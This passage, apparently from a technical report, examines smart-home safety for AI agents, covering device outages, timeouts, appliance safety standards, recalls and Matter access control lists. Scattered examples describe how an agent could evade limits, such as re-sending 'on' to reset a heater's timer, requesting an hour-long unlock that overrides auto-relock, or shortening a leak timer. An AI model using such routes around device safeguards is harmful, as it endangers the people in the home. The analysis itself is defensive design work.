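| Portable heater | Off, and stays off when power returns | Off after a time limit | Off after a time limit |
| Central heating | Frost protection if it has backup power | Stored schedule | Stored schedule, with a minimum temperature |

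### Outages in 2016, 2017 and 2025

In January 2016, a bug in the previous month's software update drained the batteries of Nest thermostats and left some unable to control the heating, according to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016). The bug had taken about two weeks to appear. In NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, one owner who had set his thermostat to 70°F (21°C) describes waking at 4 a.m. to find it off and his baby's room at 64°F (18°C). The house had not lost power, so a backup supply for the boiler would not have helped. A separate frost thermostat wired to the boiler could have kept the pipes from freezing.

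In August 2017, LockState sent its 6000i locks an update meant for the 7000i. CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017) reports that more than 500 customers' locks malfunctioned and could no longer receive updates. The company therefore couldn't repair them remotely. Physical keys still worked, according to Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of ‘smart’ locks bricked by flubbed remote update*, but were little help to Airbnb guests who had only a code. Checking the lock's model before installation, as METI recommends for appliance updates, would probably have prevented the failure.

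The Amazon cloud outage of October 20, 2025, began around 3:11 a.m. Eastern time. Amazon traced it to the system that converts web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. Users reported that Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers had stopped working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).

During an AWS outage, some Eight Sleep beds, which heat and cool the mattress, were stuck with the heat on, while others stayed in a sitting position. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that one woman unplugged hers. The beds had temperature buttons, but these also needed an internet connection, according to *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea*. A device's buttons provide a manual fallback only if they work without the manufacturer's servers.

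Consumer guides from 2026 cover preparing for outages in general. *The power went out. Does your smart garage door open?* (Komando, 2026) recommends a 10-minute test before a storm. A household that runs this test will learn more about its own lock than it could from news reports.

We can't determine from these cases how often such failures happen. If 5,000 customers owned the affected LockState model, 500 failures would be 10 percent, but with 50,000 customers it would be 1 percent. Nest's update fixed the problem for 99.5 percent of affected owners, according to IBTimes UK's *Nest not working*, but we can't work out the number of owners from that percentage. Airbnb told Gizmodo Australia that it had no tally of affected hosts.

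News outlets also favor failures that are large or strange. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes Dexerto's *AWS crash causes $2,000 Smart Beds to overheat and get stuck upright* (2025). A lock whose batteries die while it is unlocked is unlikely to make the news, even if that happens far more often.

### Time limits and manual controls

A timeout makes a device change state if it hasn't received a message for a set period. For example, a heater started remotely could turn off unless the agent renews the command every 10 minutes. This protects against a lost connection or a crashed agent, but not against an agent that keeps renewing a bad command.

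An agent could get around a heater's two-hour maximum run time by sending "on" again every hour, if each command restarts the timer. The heater should count the total time, or require someone to press a button on it before another run.

Leak detectors also use time limits. McClure describes a common setting that closes the water valve when flow stays above 10 percent of the maximum for 15 minutes. Washing machines exceed that flow, but not for that long. In a house with a maximum flow of 40 liters a minute, the threshold would be 4 liters a minute. A broken toilet supply line leaking 3.8 liters a minute would never trigger the valve, and would release about 5,500 liters in a day.

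Shortening the time limit creates a different risk in a house with multipurpose plumbing, because the flow to a running sprinkler can resemble the flow from a burst pipe. The City of Seattle requires sprinklers supplied by a tank or well to have enough water for 7 minutes of operation in a small single-story home and 10 minutes in a larger one. An agent that cut the leak timer from 15 minutes to 5 could shut off the sprinklers before either period ended. Changes to such timers should be in at least the confirmed tier, and they should be barred in a house with sprinklers.

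Manual controls work only if people at home can use them. According to Moen's *How do I use the manual shutoff?*, operating the company's water valve by hand requires the hex key that comes with it. If nobody can find the key quickly, the valve may stay open for much of a flood.

### When an agent stops halfway

If an agent tries to close a window before turning on the air conditioning and the window jams open, the cooled air may escape. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that runs on a home hub and treats such a sequence as all or nothing. If a necessary command fails, SafeHome stops the sequence, reverses the earlier commands and tells the user.

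SafeHome lets users mark each command as "must" or "best-effort". When someone leaves for work, locking the door might be a "must" and turning off the lights "best-effort", so a broken lamp won't prevent the door from locking. Some actions, such as watering the garden for 15 minutes, cannot be reversed. For these, SafeHome either returns the device to its earlier state, in this case by turning the sprinkler off, or follows an undo step the user has supplied.

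Returning to the earlier state can be dangerous. If a bedtime sequence locks the door and then arms the alarm, and both are "must" commands, a faulty alarm would cause SafeHome to unlock the door. The user would need to supply an undo step that leaves the door locked.

SafeHome also needs the whole sequence in advance. An agent like SAGE chooses each step as it goes, so the hub can't distinguish an agent that has finished from one that has crashed. Even without a complete plan, the agent can still include the end of an action in the command that starts it, by sending "heat for 40 minutes" instead of sending "on" and then "off" 40 minutes later. The device will then stop on time even if the agent sends no further commands.

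The agent can also order its commands so that every intermediate state is safe. Before a long holiday, it should turn off the water heater and then close the main water valve. If it stops between the two commands, the heater is off and the water is on, which is harmless. In the opposite order, stopping partway could leave the heater running without a supply of cold water.

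## Safety standards for remote control of cooking, heating and garage doors

Product safety standards largely determine whether an oven may accept remote commands, and therefore whether an agent can preheat it. The US standard for electric ranges, for example, allows a phone to start the oven but not the burners above it. These rules were written with phone apps and timers in mind, but they also apply to agents because the appliance receives the same command either way.

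A standard shows what a manufacturer must build to earn certification, but not whether the appliance in someone's kitchen works that way. Recall notices provide some evidence, but they include only the incidents that owners reported and often omit the cause.

### How standards bind

US standards for heaters and ranges come from UL, a safety organization. CPSC describes the heater standard, UL 1278, as voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignores it may struggle to sell heaters because many large retailers want a certification mark. To get one, the manufacturer has a company such as Intertek test the product.

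Certification also requires manufacturers to meet revised standards. UL added rules for connected heaters in September 2017. According to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) on heaters, Intertek tested new models against these rules immediately unless the applicant asked in writing for the old version. Models that were already certified would lose their certification if they didn't comply by March 1, 2019. The new rules didn't change heaters already in people's homes.

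Revisions can take years to reach every certified model. Manufacturers had almost three years, from November 2017 to September 2020, to make ranges meet new rules on remote operation, meaning control from out of sight of the appliance. With the same delay, if UL adopted a rule on AI agents in January 2027, it wouldn't bind existing models until November 2029.

Many other countries base their rules on standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC describes its standards as recommendations and leaves testing to independent certification bodies. National committees decide when to adopt a standard and may change parts of it. The latest edition of the standard for ovens and hobs was published in August 2024, and the responsible committee recommended adoption between August 2025 and August 2027, so an oven bought today may follow either that edition or the previous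 one.

Once a company recalls a product in consultation with CPSC, US law prohibits anyone from selling it, even if both the recall and the standard behind it were voluntary.

### Ovens and cooktops in the United States

A supplement to UL 858, the standard for household electric ranges, covers "smart enabled" ranges. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) on ranges reproduces the supplement's main rules as UL revised them in November 2017. The rules classify cooking modes as attended or unattended, depending on whether a person normally stays nearby. Cooktop burners and broiling with the door open are attended, and the supplement prohibits operating them remotely. Baking, steaming and broiling with the door closed are unattended, and an owner may start them remotely after someone has enabled remote operation at the range.

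Enabling remote control takes one physical action, such as pressing a button or moving a switch. After that, the owner can use the remote functions repeatedly, "regardless of door openings or local use of the appliance".

UL apparently dropped two stricter arrangements in the same revision. In one, the user programmed the oven by phone, and the program was void unless someone pressed a start button on the range within 10 minutes. In the other, someone armed the range with the oven door closed, and opening the door before heating began canceled the remote operation.

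Suppose an owner enables remote operation in January. In March, a guest clears the counter by putting a plastic cutting board in the oven, and that evening the agent preheats the oven to 200 °C. The old door rule would have kept the oven from starting because the guest had opened the door, but under the revised rule it can start. The main protection left is the manual's warning not to store flammable items in, on or near the appliance, which the guest has probably never seen.

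The change is reasonable because, under the door rule, people who cook every day would have to arm the oven again after each meal if they wanted to preheat it from work. Many would forget, so they would get little use from the feature. Manufacturers can also keep the door rule, since the warning applies only to ranges that stay enabled after the door opens. But for an agent, the revised rule turns arming at the appliance into a standing permission, much like choosing "always allow" for a tool.

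Self-cleaning needs more preparation. Someone must select the self-clean mode and set the remote mode at the range, and the door must lock before anyone can start the cycle remotely. An agent can therefore choose when the cleaning starts, but only after a person has selected it at the range.

Once the oven is running, the supplement allows remote changes and cancellation, so an agent could raise a bake from 150 to 250 °C with nobody in the kitchen. The rule on cancellation mentions only unattended cooking, so it is less clear whether a phone may turn off a burner that someone left on. Matter's "OffOnly" feature for cooktops covers that case.

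Remote commands must not disable or weaken protective functions, such as temperature limits and door interlocks, or use a protective control for routine regulation. An oven would fail the second requirement if a remote program bypassed its thermostat and repeatedly let the temperature climb until the cut-out opened, even if the cut-out worked every time. Users may upload cooking programs, and the rule doesn't require a person to have written them. An agent could write a new roasting program and send it to the oven, as long as the program didn't alter a protective function.

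### The international rules

IEC 60335-1, the general appliance standard, defines remote operation as control by a command that someone or something can initiate out of sight of the appliance. It gives the appliance's own controls priority over remote commands, and it also has two rules that affect an agent directly.

Before an appliance starts remotely, the operator must set how long it will run, unless it switches itself off after a cycle or can safely run indefinitely. A compliant heater without either exemption would reject "on" but accept "on for 40 minutes".

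The appliance must also be armed by hand and show that it is armed, again unless remote operation poses no hazard. The indicator warns people at home, who may not see the settings on the owner's phone. For example, a light on the oven door tells someone about to store a tray in the oven that it may start remotely.

The standard for ovens and hobs builds on these rules. IEC (2024) lists new requirements for the remote operation of ovens among the main changes in its seventh edition, and these are in the same clause as the arming rule. It also lists requirements for systems, including remote ones, that automatically regulate an induction hob. An annex gives optional guidance on when to apply remote operation to induction hobs.

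The international approach differs from UL 858, which prohibits remote operation of any cooktop, whatever its heat source. Induction makes the international approach easier to defend. An induction hob heats the pan through a magnetic field, so a dish towel left on a bare hob is far less likely to catch fire than one on a glowing coil.

UL 858 requires some of this protection. Under rules added in February 2017, an induction burner must shut off when the pan has been gone for more than 30 seconds, and someone must reset it by hand before it heats again. Intertek also describes a test for forgotten cutlery, in which a thin iron bar about the length of a finger lies on the hob at its highest setting and may warm by no more than 35 °C. Neither rule prevents an induction hob from heating a pan of oil until it ignites, so a remote command to raise the heat under an unattended pan is still dangerous.

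### Space heaters

The 2017 supplement to UL 1278 covers any heater that receives and responds to commands from "a wireless or remote location control device". This wording would include commands from an AI agent as well as those from a phone.

Manufacturers have read the supplement differently. In October 2021, Dyson told US owners that they couldn't control the heating function of its connected heaters through its app. Stuart (2021), the company's community manager, gave UL 1278 as the reason in *Heating control in the App* and wrote that heaters made before March 2019 didn't have to comply. He told owners to use the handheld remote instead, which usually keeps them in the same room as the heater.

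He also described UL 1278 as a US government requirement, but CPSC describes it as voluntary. The supplement probably doesn't ban wireless heating altogether, since UL would have little reason to write detailed requirements for connected heaters that nobody could sell. Dyson may have decided that meeting the requirements wasn't worth the cost. Other companies kept selling app-controlled heaters in the United States.

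For a long time, UL 1278 addressed fires started by heaters but not room temperature, though a heater can make a room lethally hot without igniting anything. CPSC's *A Preliminary Analysis of Hyperthermia Deaths*, a staff report from March 2019, examined deaths from overheating in rooms with electric heaters. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2024) covers a revision, effective February 2024, that requires manuals to warn about hyperthermia and about leaving a heater running unattended in a confined space with an infant.

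A warning in the manual is weak protection against an agent that sets an infant's room to 35 °C, because the parents may have read the manual without ever imagining that the agent would choose that temperature.

The next revision, which UL published in May 2025, requires movable heaters to have a tip-over switch unless they are rated at 208 volts or more. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2025) gives manufacturers until December 12, 2028, to comply. Until then, a movable heater without the switch can still be certified if it passes the tests in another way. The revision does not change the requirements for wireless control.

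### Garage doors

A closing garage door can trap and kill a child, so in 1990 Congress wrote the industry's standard into law. The federal rule, 16 CFR 1211, applies to residential openers made since 1993 and follows the entrapment requirements of UL 325. Unlike UL 1278, the rule is mandatory for manufacturers.

A garage door must protect people in more than one way. If it touches an obstacle while closing, it has to reverse within two seconds. Most openers also have a light beam across the doorway, a few inches above the floor, and reverse the door when something breaks the beam. If the beam fails or someone unplugs it, the door will normally close only while a person holds down the wall button, where they can usually see the doorway.

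Closing a garage door remotely leaves no one there to watch it, so the rule adds a warning. A sound and a flashing light must run for at least five seconds before an unattended closing begins. This applies whether the command comes from a phone or from a timer that closes the door at night. If the opener can't give the warning, the accessory that adds remote control must.

The rule also allows only one retry if an obstacle or the light beam stops an unattended closing. After a second failure, the system must suspend unattended closing until someone uses an ordinary control. An agent would therefore get two attempts before a person would have to look at what was in the way.

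These garage door protections suit agents better than most of the rules for ovens and heaters, because they don't depend on what the sender of a command knows. A five-second alarm warns a child in the doorway whether the command came from a parent, a timer or a language model acting in error. But the rule covers only the danger from the moving door and doesn't limit who may open it.

A homemade connection can also bypass the warning. If a hobbyist wires a small relay to the terminals of the wall button, the opener responds to each signal as it would to a button press, and the door closes without an alarm. The reversing mechanism and the light beam would still work.

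### Attended and unattended appliances in Japan

The main distinction in METI's 2021 guidelines is between appliances that people attend to during use and those that run unattended. Under the guidelines, attended appliances such as irons, sewing machines, hair care appliances and most cooking appliances should generally not accept remote operation. They have features such as hot or moving parts that people can touch, or a purpose that makes sense only when the operator is present.

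A new design can make remote control safe for an appliance that was previously unsuitable, and METI gives the example of an iron that works without burning anyone. METI also warns manufacturers that customers who see a "start" button in an app will assume that starting the appliance remotely is safe.

Unattended appliances can accept remote operation, but the manufacturer has to consider indirect harm to people nearby. METI's list of such harm includes heat stroke, drowning, carbon monoxide poisoning, dizziness, nausea, and fires and burns that the appliance causes indirectly. The danger often depends on what else is happening in the house. For example, running a bath becomes dangerous if a toddler gets into the bathroom, and turning off a fan is more dangerous when a gas heater is burning in the same room. METI also says that a ventilation system that has to run 24 hours a day under Japan's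 building law should not accept remote commands that would interfere with its continuous operation.

METI's test for remote operation is whether the operator can see the appliance, so an operator in the next room counts as "out of sight". Someone on the sofa who asks an agent to start the oven in the kitchen is operating it remotely, even though they could walk over in a few seconds. Many platforms instead treat being at home as reassuring.

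The person near the appliance should be able to override remote commands. If giving priority to the appliance's own controls isn't enough to avoid indirect harm, METI recommends a switch that disconnects the appliance from the network. If an agent keeps turning on a heater that a grandparent keeps turning off, the grandparent could use the switch to stop the agent without knowing its password or even that it exists.

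The American, international and Japanese rules ask for different things before an appliance starts:

| Rule | Binding force | Before a remote start |
|---|---|---|
| UL 858, ranges | Voluntary, enforced through certification | Oven armed once at the range, cooktop excluded |
| IEC 60335-1, appliances in general | Depends on national adoption | Armed at the appliance, with an indicator and a set run time, unless remote operation is harmless |
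| 16 CFR 1211, garage doors | US federal law | Sound and light for at least five seconds before closing |
| METI guidelines | Voluntary | Attended appliances basically excluded |

### The Govee recall

The Govee recall of November 7, 2024, covered six models of connected space heater, with about 512,500 units in the United States and 48,600 in Canada. The heaters sold for $30 to $150, mostly online, from September 2021 to September 2024. The companies had 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn.

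CPSC attributed the risk to the heaters' wireless control features but did not state that remote commands caused the 113 incidents. Some of those heaters may have overheated after a person pressed a button on the casing, so the total may include incidents that did not involve remote control.

Half a million connected heaters that didn't meet the safety standard reached American homes. The industry had foreseen the hazard and written requirements for it, which had applied to certified models for two and a half years before the first of these heaters went on sale.

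At least one of the models, the Govee H7132, carried Intertek's ETL mark, which is supposed to show that a heater meets the standard (Intertek, 2024). Intertek doesn't explain how a heater with this problem came to carry the mark. Its testers could have missed the problem, or Govee could have changed the heater or its software after the tests. Connected products are particularly vulnerable to the second possibility, because a company can add a wireless feature to a heater long after it was certified. Either way, a buyer who checked for a mark before connecting an agent to this heater would have been misled.

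To get a refund, owners had to unplug the heater, cut its cord and send a photograph. Govee did not offer a software update as a remedy, although the heaters could connect to a network. The fault may therefore have been in the hardware, but an update would also have missed any heaters that owners had never connected.

A smaller recall that July involved a hazard closer to the one agents pose. CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024) covered about 99,400 heaters that could "turn on without user input". Atomi had one report of this and none of injuries. The notice doesn't give the cause, which could have been a software bug, a stray command or a faulty relay. Only protection in the heater itself would help in all three cases.

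### Ranges switched on by people and pets

Appliances were starting by accident long before AI agents could control them. In August 2024, Samsung recalled about 1.12 million electric ranges because people or pets could turn the front-mounted knobs by bumping into them, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024). Samsung had received more than 300 reports of this happening since 2013. ABC News' *Samsung is recalling more than 1 million electric ranges* reports about 250 fires and 40 injuries, eight of which needed medical attention. Pets died in seven of the fires.

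LG recalled about 500,000 ranges for the same hazard six months later, according to CPSC's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2025). CBS News reported at least 86 accidental activations, more than 28 fires and at least eight minor injuries. Gas ranges also have the problem, and CPSC's *Best Buy Recalls Insignia Gas Ranges* covers about 3,820 of them, with one report of a bumped knob and no injuries.

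| Recall | US units | Reports | Fires | US units per fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung ranges | 1,120,905 | Over 300 | About 250 | 4,500 |
| LG ranges | 500,000 | At least 86 | More than 28 | 18,000 |
| Govee heaters | 512,500 | 113 | 7 | 73,000 |
| Atomi heaters | 99,400 | 1 | None listed | – |
| Insignia gas ranges | 3,820 | 1 | None listed | – |

Per unit sold, the Samsung ranges had about 16 times as many reported fires as the Govee heaters. Longer use explains much of this gap, since Samsung sold its ranges for 11 years and Govee sold its heaters for three. If sales were steady, the average range had been in use for about 5.6 years at the time of the recall and the average heater for 1.5. The ranges would then have had roughly one reported fire per 25,000 range-years and the heaters one per 110,000 heater-years, about a fourfold difference. Most people also use a range all year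 and a heater only in winter, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The comparison is too rough to rank the two hazards, but it does not support the assumption that a physical control is automatically safer than a wireless one.

This matters for rules that rely on arming at the appliance, because a dog can lean on a knob, so contact with the range doesn't always mean that someone intends to use it. UL 858 allows a single button press to enable remote operation, so a bump could enable it too, and it would stay enabled after the dog had left. Requiring a press and hold, which the standard also allows, would make this much less likely.

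Samsung's remedy was a free set of knob locks or covers. *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024), Justia's copy of the CPSC announcement, also says that owners of Wi-Fi ranges can turn on a phone alert for a burner in use. The cover prevents the accident, but the alert helps only if someone sees it in time and can act on it, which a person on a plane can't do. An agent that watched for the alert and could send "off" but never "on" would be a modest improvement.

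The range standards may eventually change as well. According to CPSC's *Staff meeting with Independent/Joint Task Group on Range Knobs* (2025), a task group met that June to discuss possible proposals for addressing accidental activation in the gas and electric standards, 12 years after the earliest of Samsung's reports.

### A person's command and an agent's

None of these rules distinguishes a command that an agent chose from one that a person sent. UL 858 uses the term "the user" throughout, while UL 1278 refers to the device that sends the command. The garage door rule depends on whether someone is attending the door. METI comes closest, since in 2021 it defined an operator as a person, but it included no rule for software that decides on its own. UL's 2025 changes to its heater standard don't make the distinction either.

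Protections built into the appliance work even though the standards don't mention AI agents. If an oven blocks remote commands to start its burners, it blocks them from an agent as well as from a phone, however the agent interprets the rule.

Protections that depend on what the operator knows are less secure. UL 858 relies on a manual to tell people to keep flammable things out of an armed oven, and METI wants manufacturers to tell remote operators about risks and the limits of automatic shutoffs. When an agent sends the command, the person who read the warning may not know that the oven is about to start, and the agent may never have been given the manual.

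METI also suggests requiring a "double action" to prevent mistakes, such as a second tap before an app sends a command. This works for people because they rarely make the same accidental tap twice. An agent that has misunderstood a request will confirm the command too, so the second step helps only if a person has to take it.

Under METI's guidelines, an appliance runs with human attention only if a person can notice that something is wrong and act on it. A system that monitors the surroundings doesn't count, however well it works. An iron is therefore unattended even if an agent watches it through a camera, and so is a hob if only an agent checks the kitchen before turning it on.

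## The Matter specification: who may read, operate and configure a device

The appliance standards apply the same rules to every sender, but Matter lets a device give different controllers different rights. Each Matter device stores an access control list that sets which controllers may use which of its functions. Someone setting up an agent could use these lists to let the agent dim the lamps and read the thermometer while giving it no access to the front door lock.

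A specification shows what a compliant device must support, and therefore what someone could set up, but not whether Apple, Google or any other platform offers those settings to its users.

### Fabrics, commissioning and controllers

A controller is anything that sends commands to Matter devices, such as a phone or a hub. A fabric is a group of devices and controllers that trust certificates from the same source, usually one platform. A household with both Apple Home and Google Home normally has two fabrics, and a lamp can belong to both. The fabrics stay separate, and each uses a slot on the lamp, according to matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6*.

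Commissioning adds a device to a fabric. The owner typically scans a code on the lamp, and the phone uses the passcode in it to open a protected connection. This connection gives the phone full rights, which it uses to install a certificate for the fabric on the lamp. The same step writes the first entry in the lamp's access control list, according to the *Access Control Guide* in the Matter SDK, a shared code base that manufacturers can build on. The entry gives the platform full rights over the whole device.

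An agent that commissions devices itself would become their administrator and could rewrite their access control lists. To have fewer rights, it has to join a fabric that someone else administers.

Matter divides a device's functions into endpoints and clusters. An endpoint represents a single function of the product, such as one socket on a power strip, according to Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Data Model and device types*. A cluster is a named group of settings and commands on an endpoint, such as On/Off or Door Lock.

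### The four fields of an entry

Each entry in the list has four fields:

- **Privilege:** how much the entry allows.
- **Authentication mode:** how the sender proves its identity, either with its own certificate or as a member of a group.
- **Subjects:** the controllers or groups that receive the privilege.
- **Targets:** the clusters, endpoints or types of device that the privilege covers.

Matter has four privileges in ordinary use, and each includes all those above it in this table. The table follows the wording of version 1.5.1 of the specification, as Matter.js reproduces it.

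| Privilege | What it adds |
|---|---|
| View | Reading the device's state |
| Operate | Using the device's main function |
| Manage | Changing its lasting settings |
| Administer | Reading and changing the access control list |

If an entry lists no subjects, it applies to every controller that uses the stated authentication mode, and if it lists no targets, it covers the whole device. Entries can only grant rights, so an administrator can't cancel part of a broad entry by adding a narrower one.

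### How a lamp checks one command

Suppose the agent's controller has the number 5001 on its fabric and sends "On" to a lamp.

1. The lamp identifies the sender's fabric and number from the certificate behind the connection.
2. It looks up the privilege that the command requires. Most commands, including this one, require Operate.
3. It searches the entries for that fabric. One entry has to match on all four fields: it must grant Operate or higher, accept certificates, include 5001 among its subjects and cover the On/Off cluster on that endpoint.
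4. If it finds such an entry, it goes on to process the command. Otherwise it replies "Access Denied".

A single entry must match the whole request. If one entry lets 5001 view the lamp and another lets the hub operate it, 5001 still can't turn it on.

The check also doesn't cover the reason for a command, so the lamp would accept an "On" that an agent sent by mistake at 3 a.m. just as it would accept an appropriate one at dusk.

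### Giving an agent the lights but not the lock

Suppose the home's hub is controller 1001 and commissioned every device. The hub could then write these entries, all with certificates as the authentication mode:

| Device | Hub (1001) | Agent's controller (5001) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion sensor | Administer, whole device | View, whole device |
| Thermometer | Administer, whole device | View, whole device |
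| Lamp | Administer, whole device | Operate, On/Off and Level Control clusters |
| Front door lock | Administer, whole device | No entry |

Level Control is the cluster for dimming. The agent has no entry on the lock, so it can't even read whether the door is locked. If the owner wants the agent to check the lock at bedtime, the hub can add a View entry to the lock's list, which still wouldn't let the agent move the bolt.

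The Matter SDK can't add or remove a single access control entry, so the hub has to replace the whole list. The device applies each part of the new list as it processes it, so the hub must put its own Administer entry first or it may lose its rights before the write finishes.

The example gets harder if the devices are behind a bridge, a box that connects non-Matter products to Matter. The bridge may present six lamps, a lock and a plug for a space heater as endpoints of one device, with one list for all of them. An entry with blank targets would then include the lock. An entry for the On/Off cluster would leave out the lock but include the heater's plug, which uses the same cluster as the lamps.

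The safest solution is to list each lamp's endpoint, but space is limited. The Matter SDK's guide guarantees only three entries per fabric, with three targets each, while the machine-readable definition from the Connectivity Standards Alliance (2021) sets the minimum at four. After the hub's own entry, two or three remain, enough for six or nine lamps. An entry for "all lights" would be simpler, and the specification allows targets by device type, but according to the guide, the SDK doesn't support this yet.

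Owners can at least find out when an agent's rights change, because a device generates an event whenever an administrator edits its access control list. The event identifies that administrator, and a platform could use it to alert the owner.

### Locking without unlocking

Many owners would be happy for an agent to lock the door at night but not to unlock it. Matter's access control list can't make this distinction, because a target can name a cluster, an endpoint or a device type, but not a command. Google lists locking and unlocking as separate commands within Matter's Door Lock cluster. Both require the Operate privilege, so an entry that lets the agent lock the door also lets it unlock it. Earlier platforms bundled device functions similarly, which gave apps rights they didn't need.

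The Operate privilege doesn't allow every action on a lock. For example, adding a PIN code requires Administer, so an agent with Operate could open the door for a stranger but couldn't give the stranger a code to use later.

The list can't limit the values a controller sets either. An entry that lets the agent set an oven to 150 °C also lets it set 250 °C. The oven's own maximum still applies, but it is the same for every controller, so the owner can't give the agent a lower maximum than the phone app has.

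The Alliance could separate locking from unlocking without redesigning the list. Each cluster sets the minimum privilege for each of its commands, and a device type can raise it. Matter.js gives the example of a fan whose speed settings normally require Operate but require Manage in an industrial product. If a new type of lock required Operate for locking and Manage for unlocking, an agent with Operate could lock the door but not unlock it. But anyone who unlocks the door by phone would also need Manage, which covers the lock's lasting settings too. For now, an owner who wants a lock-only agent has to rely on the home platform or the agent's own software to block the unlock command.

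### Commands that a device doesn't have

Matter's off-only rule for cooktops is stronger than any access control list, because a cooktop that follows it has no "On" command for anyone, even an administrator, to send.

The Connectivity Standards Alliance explains that some regions allow remote control of non-induction cooktops only for turning off the entire cooktop and reading its temperature setting. A gas cooktop there would appear in Matter as a single device with no separately controllable burners. An agent that noticed a forgotten pan on one burner would have to turn off all of them, a minor inconvenience for someone who has left home.

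Other cooktops can present their burners individually. These burners are also off-only, but they may have temperature control, with levels such as low, medium and high, and the rules for burners don't exclude the command that sets the level. An agent might therefore be able to turn a burner that is already on from low to high. UL 858 prohibits remote operation of cooktops in the United States, so a manufacturer selling there should leave out that command, but Matter alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

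Ovens have no off-only rule. The specification lets manufacturers omit commands or make settings read-only where local regulations require it, so two Matter ovens may accept different commands in different countries. In every country, though, it prohibits one hazardous setting, a stored start-up mode that would select a cooking mode whenever power returns.

### Timed commands and relocking

Matter requires a controller to send some sensitive commands, including lock and unlock, as timed commands. The controller first sends a short message with a time limit, and the lock rejects the command that follows if it arrives after the limit. This protects against an attacker who intercepts an unlock message and holds it back until the owner has left. It doesn't stop an agent from unlocking a door by mistake, because the agent's controller sends both messages automatically, usually too fast for a person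 to intervene.

A lock can also require a PIN in remote commands, and it can relock itself after a delay, whatever the source of the unlocking. But some locks accept a command to unlock for a stated number of seconds, which overrides the default delay for that command, according to Matter.js' *DoorLockInterface.Base*. If the owner has chosen 30 seconds, an agent with Operate could request 3,600 and leave the door unlocked for an hour. Anyone who relies on automatic relocking to limit an agent's mistakes should check whether the lock supports this command.

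### Access restriction lists

Version 1.4, from November 2024, introduced access restriction lists, which come closest to what a lock-only agent needs. Unlike an ordinary access control list, a restriction list can forbid a single command, and it applies even to administrators. The device's manufacturer or a service provider manages it.

An administrator who wants a restriction lifted can request a review. Within an hour, the device must report either that the review is complete or what the user still needs to do, such as approve the request through a link in an email. This resembles confirmation, except that the user approves a lasting right instead of a single command.

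The Alliance designed restriction lists for network equipment. Matter.js gives the example of a home router managed by an internet provider, and IoT M2M Council's *How Matter 1.4.2 improves security* also describes the lists as a feature for routers and access points. The SDK code enforces this limit. A 2024 copy kept by Pigweed accepts restrictions on only three clusters, all for managing Wi-Fi or Thread, a low-power radio network. It rejects an entry for a door lock as invalid, which rules out using a list to forbid the unlock command and create a lock-only fabric.

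Extending the lists to locks would solve only part of the problem. A restriction applies to a whole fabric, so if the agent and the owner's phone share one, forbidding the agent to unlock the door would also stop the phone from unlocking it. The lists also can't limit values, for example by capping an oven's temperature at 200 °C.

### Gates, garage doors and the 2026 versions

Version 1.5, released in November 2025, gave Matter a common way to control "closures", which include window shades, awnings, gates and garage doors (Rogerson, 2025, *Matter 1.5 adds categories and use cases*). Manufacturers can describe how a closure moves, for example by sliding or rotating, and whether it has one panel or two. Besides opening and closing, controllers can move a sliding panel partway or tilt the slats of a blind (Kolbow-Lehradt, *Smart Home*).

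The new design also reports positions precisely. The Connectivity Standards Alliance says this can show whether the garage door is closed, and an agent could check that with the View privilege alone.

Letting an agent close a garage door is riskier than letting it check the door's state. In Matter's closure design, the same "move to" command opens or closes the door, depending on the value sent with it. Even a restriction list that could forbid individual commands couldn't block opening while allowing closing, so an agent that should only close the door would need a limit on that value.

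The Matter Handbook lists two versions from 2026. Version 1.5.1, in March, was mainly about video, and version 1.6 followed in June. The Connectivity Standards Alliance doesn't mention AI agents in its announcement of version 1.6, although one new feature would suit them.

That feature is the thermostat suggestion, which must refer to one of the thermostat's presets. If the presets are 17, 20 and 22 °C, an agent that can only make suggestions cannot request 35 °C in an infant's room. But the access control list can impose this limit only if suggestions belong to a different cluster from direct temperature commands or require a lower privilege. Otherwise, an agent allowed to make suggestions can also set the temperature to 35 °C directly.

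### When an agent acts through a platform

The worked example assumed that the agent's controller had its own number and certificate. Agents that connect through a home platform usually have neither, so the lock's access list gives the agent's requests the hub's Administer rights. If the owner reduced the hub's rights to restrain the agent, the phone app would lose those rights too.

The lock's own records have the same gap. In the SDK's lock code, which BoxMatrix reproduces, a remote operation includes the numbers of the fabric and the controller responsible. After an unexplained unlocking at 2 a.m., the owner could therefore identify the hub from the lock's records, but would need the platform's records to find out whether the agent or someone's phone made the request.

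Matter 1.4.2 lets controllers verify which company an administrator belongs to, which would expose an attacker posing as a well-known platform. A genuine hub would pass this check whether or not an AI agent was sending commands through it.

A platform could solve the identity problem by giving each agent its own controller number and sending the agent's commands under that number, which Matter already supports. Certificates can also carry a tag that several controllers share, so one entry could cover every agent in the house. Each tag has a version number, and an administrator could shut out all agents with older certificates at once by raising the version number in the entry.

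Around the time of iOS 18, Apple Home didn't offer outside companies this option. In *Matter controller permissions after device commissioning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer wanted a controller with an LCD display to have View and Operate on the other devices in Apple's fabric, but those devices refused its requests. Kevin Elliott, an Apple engineer, replied that HomeKit had no mechanism for granting such rights and that he expected most platforms to reserve them for their own controllers. He suggested separate commissioning instead. Apple may have changed this since, but the thread shows that a right can exist in the specification for years without being available to users.

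With separate commissioning, the outside company creates its own fabric and becomes an administrator of every device the owner adds to it. The owner can still limit the agent's access by adding the lamps and leaving out the lock. The agent would then have no rights over the lock, though it would have more rights over the lamps than it needs.

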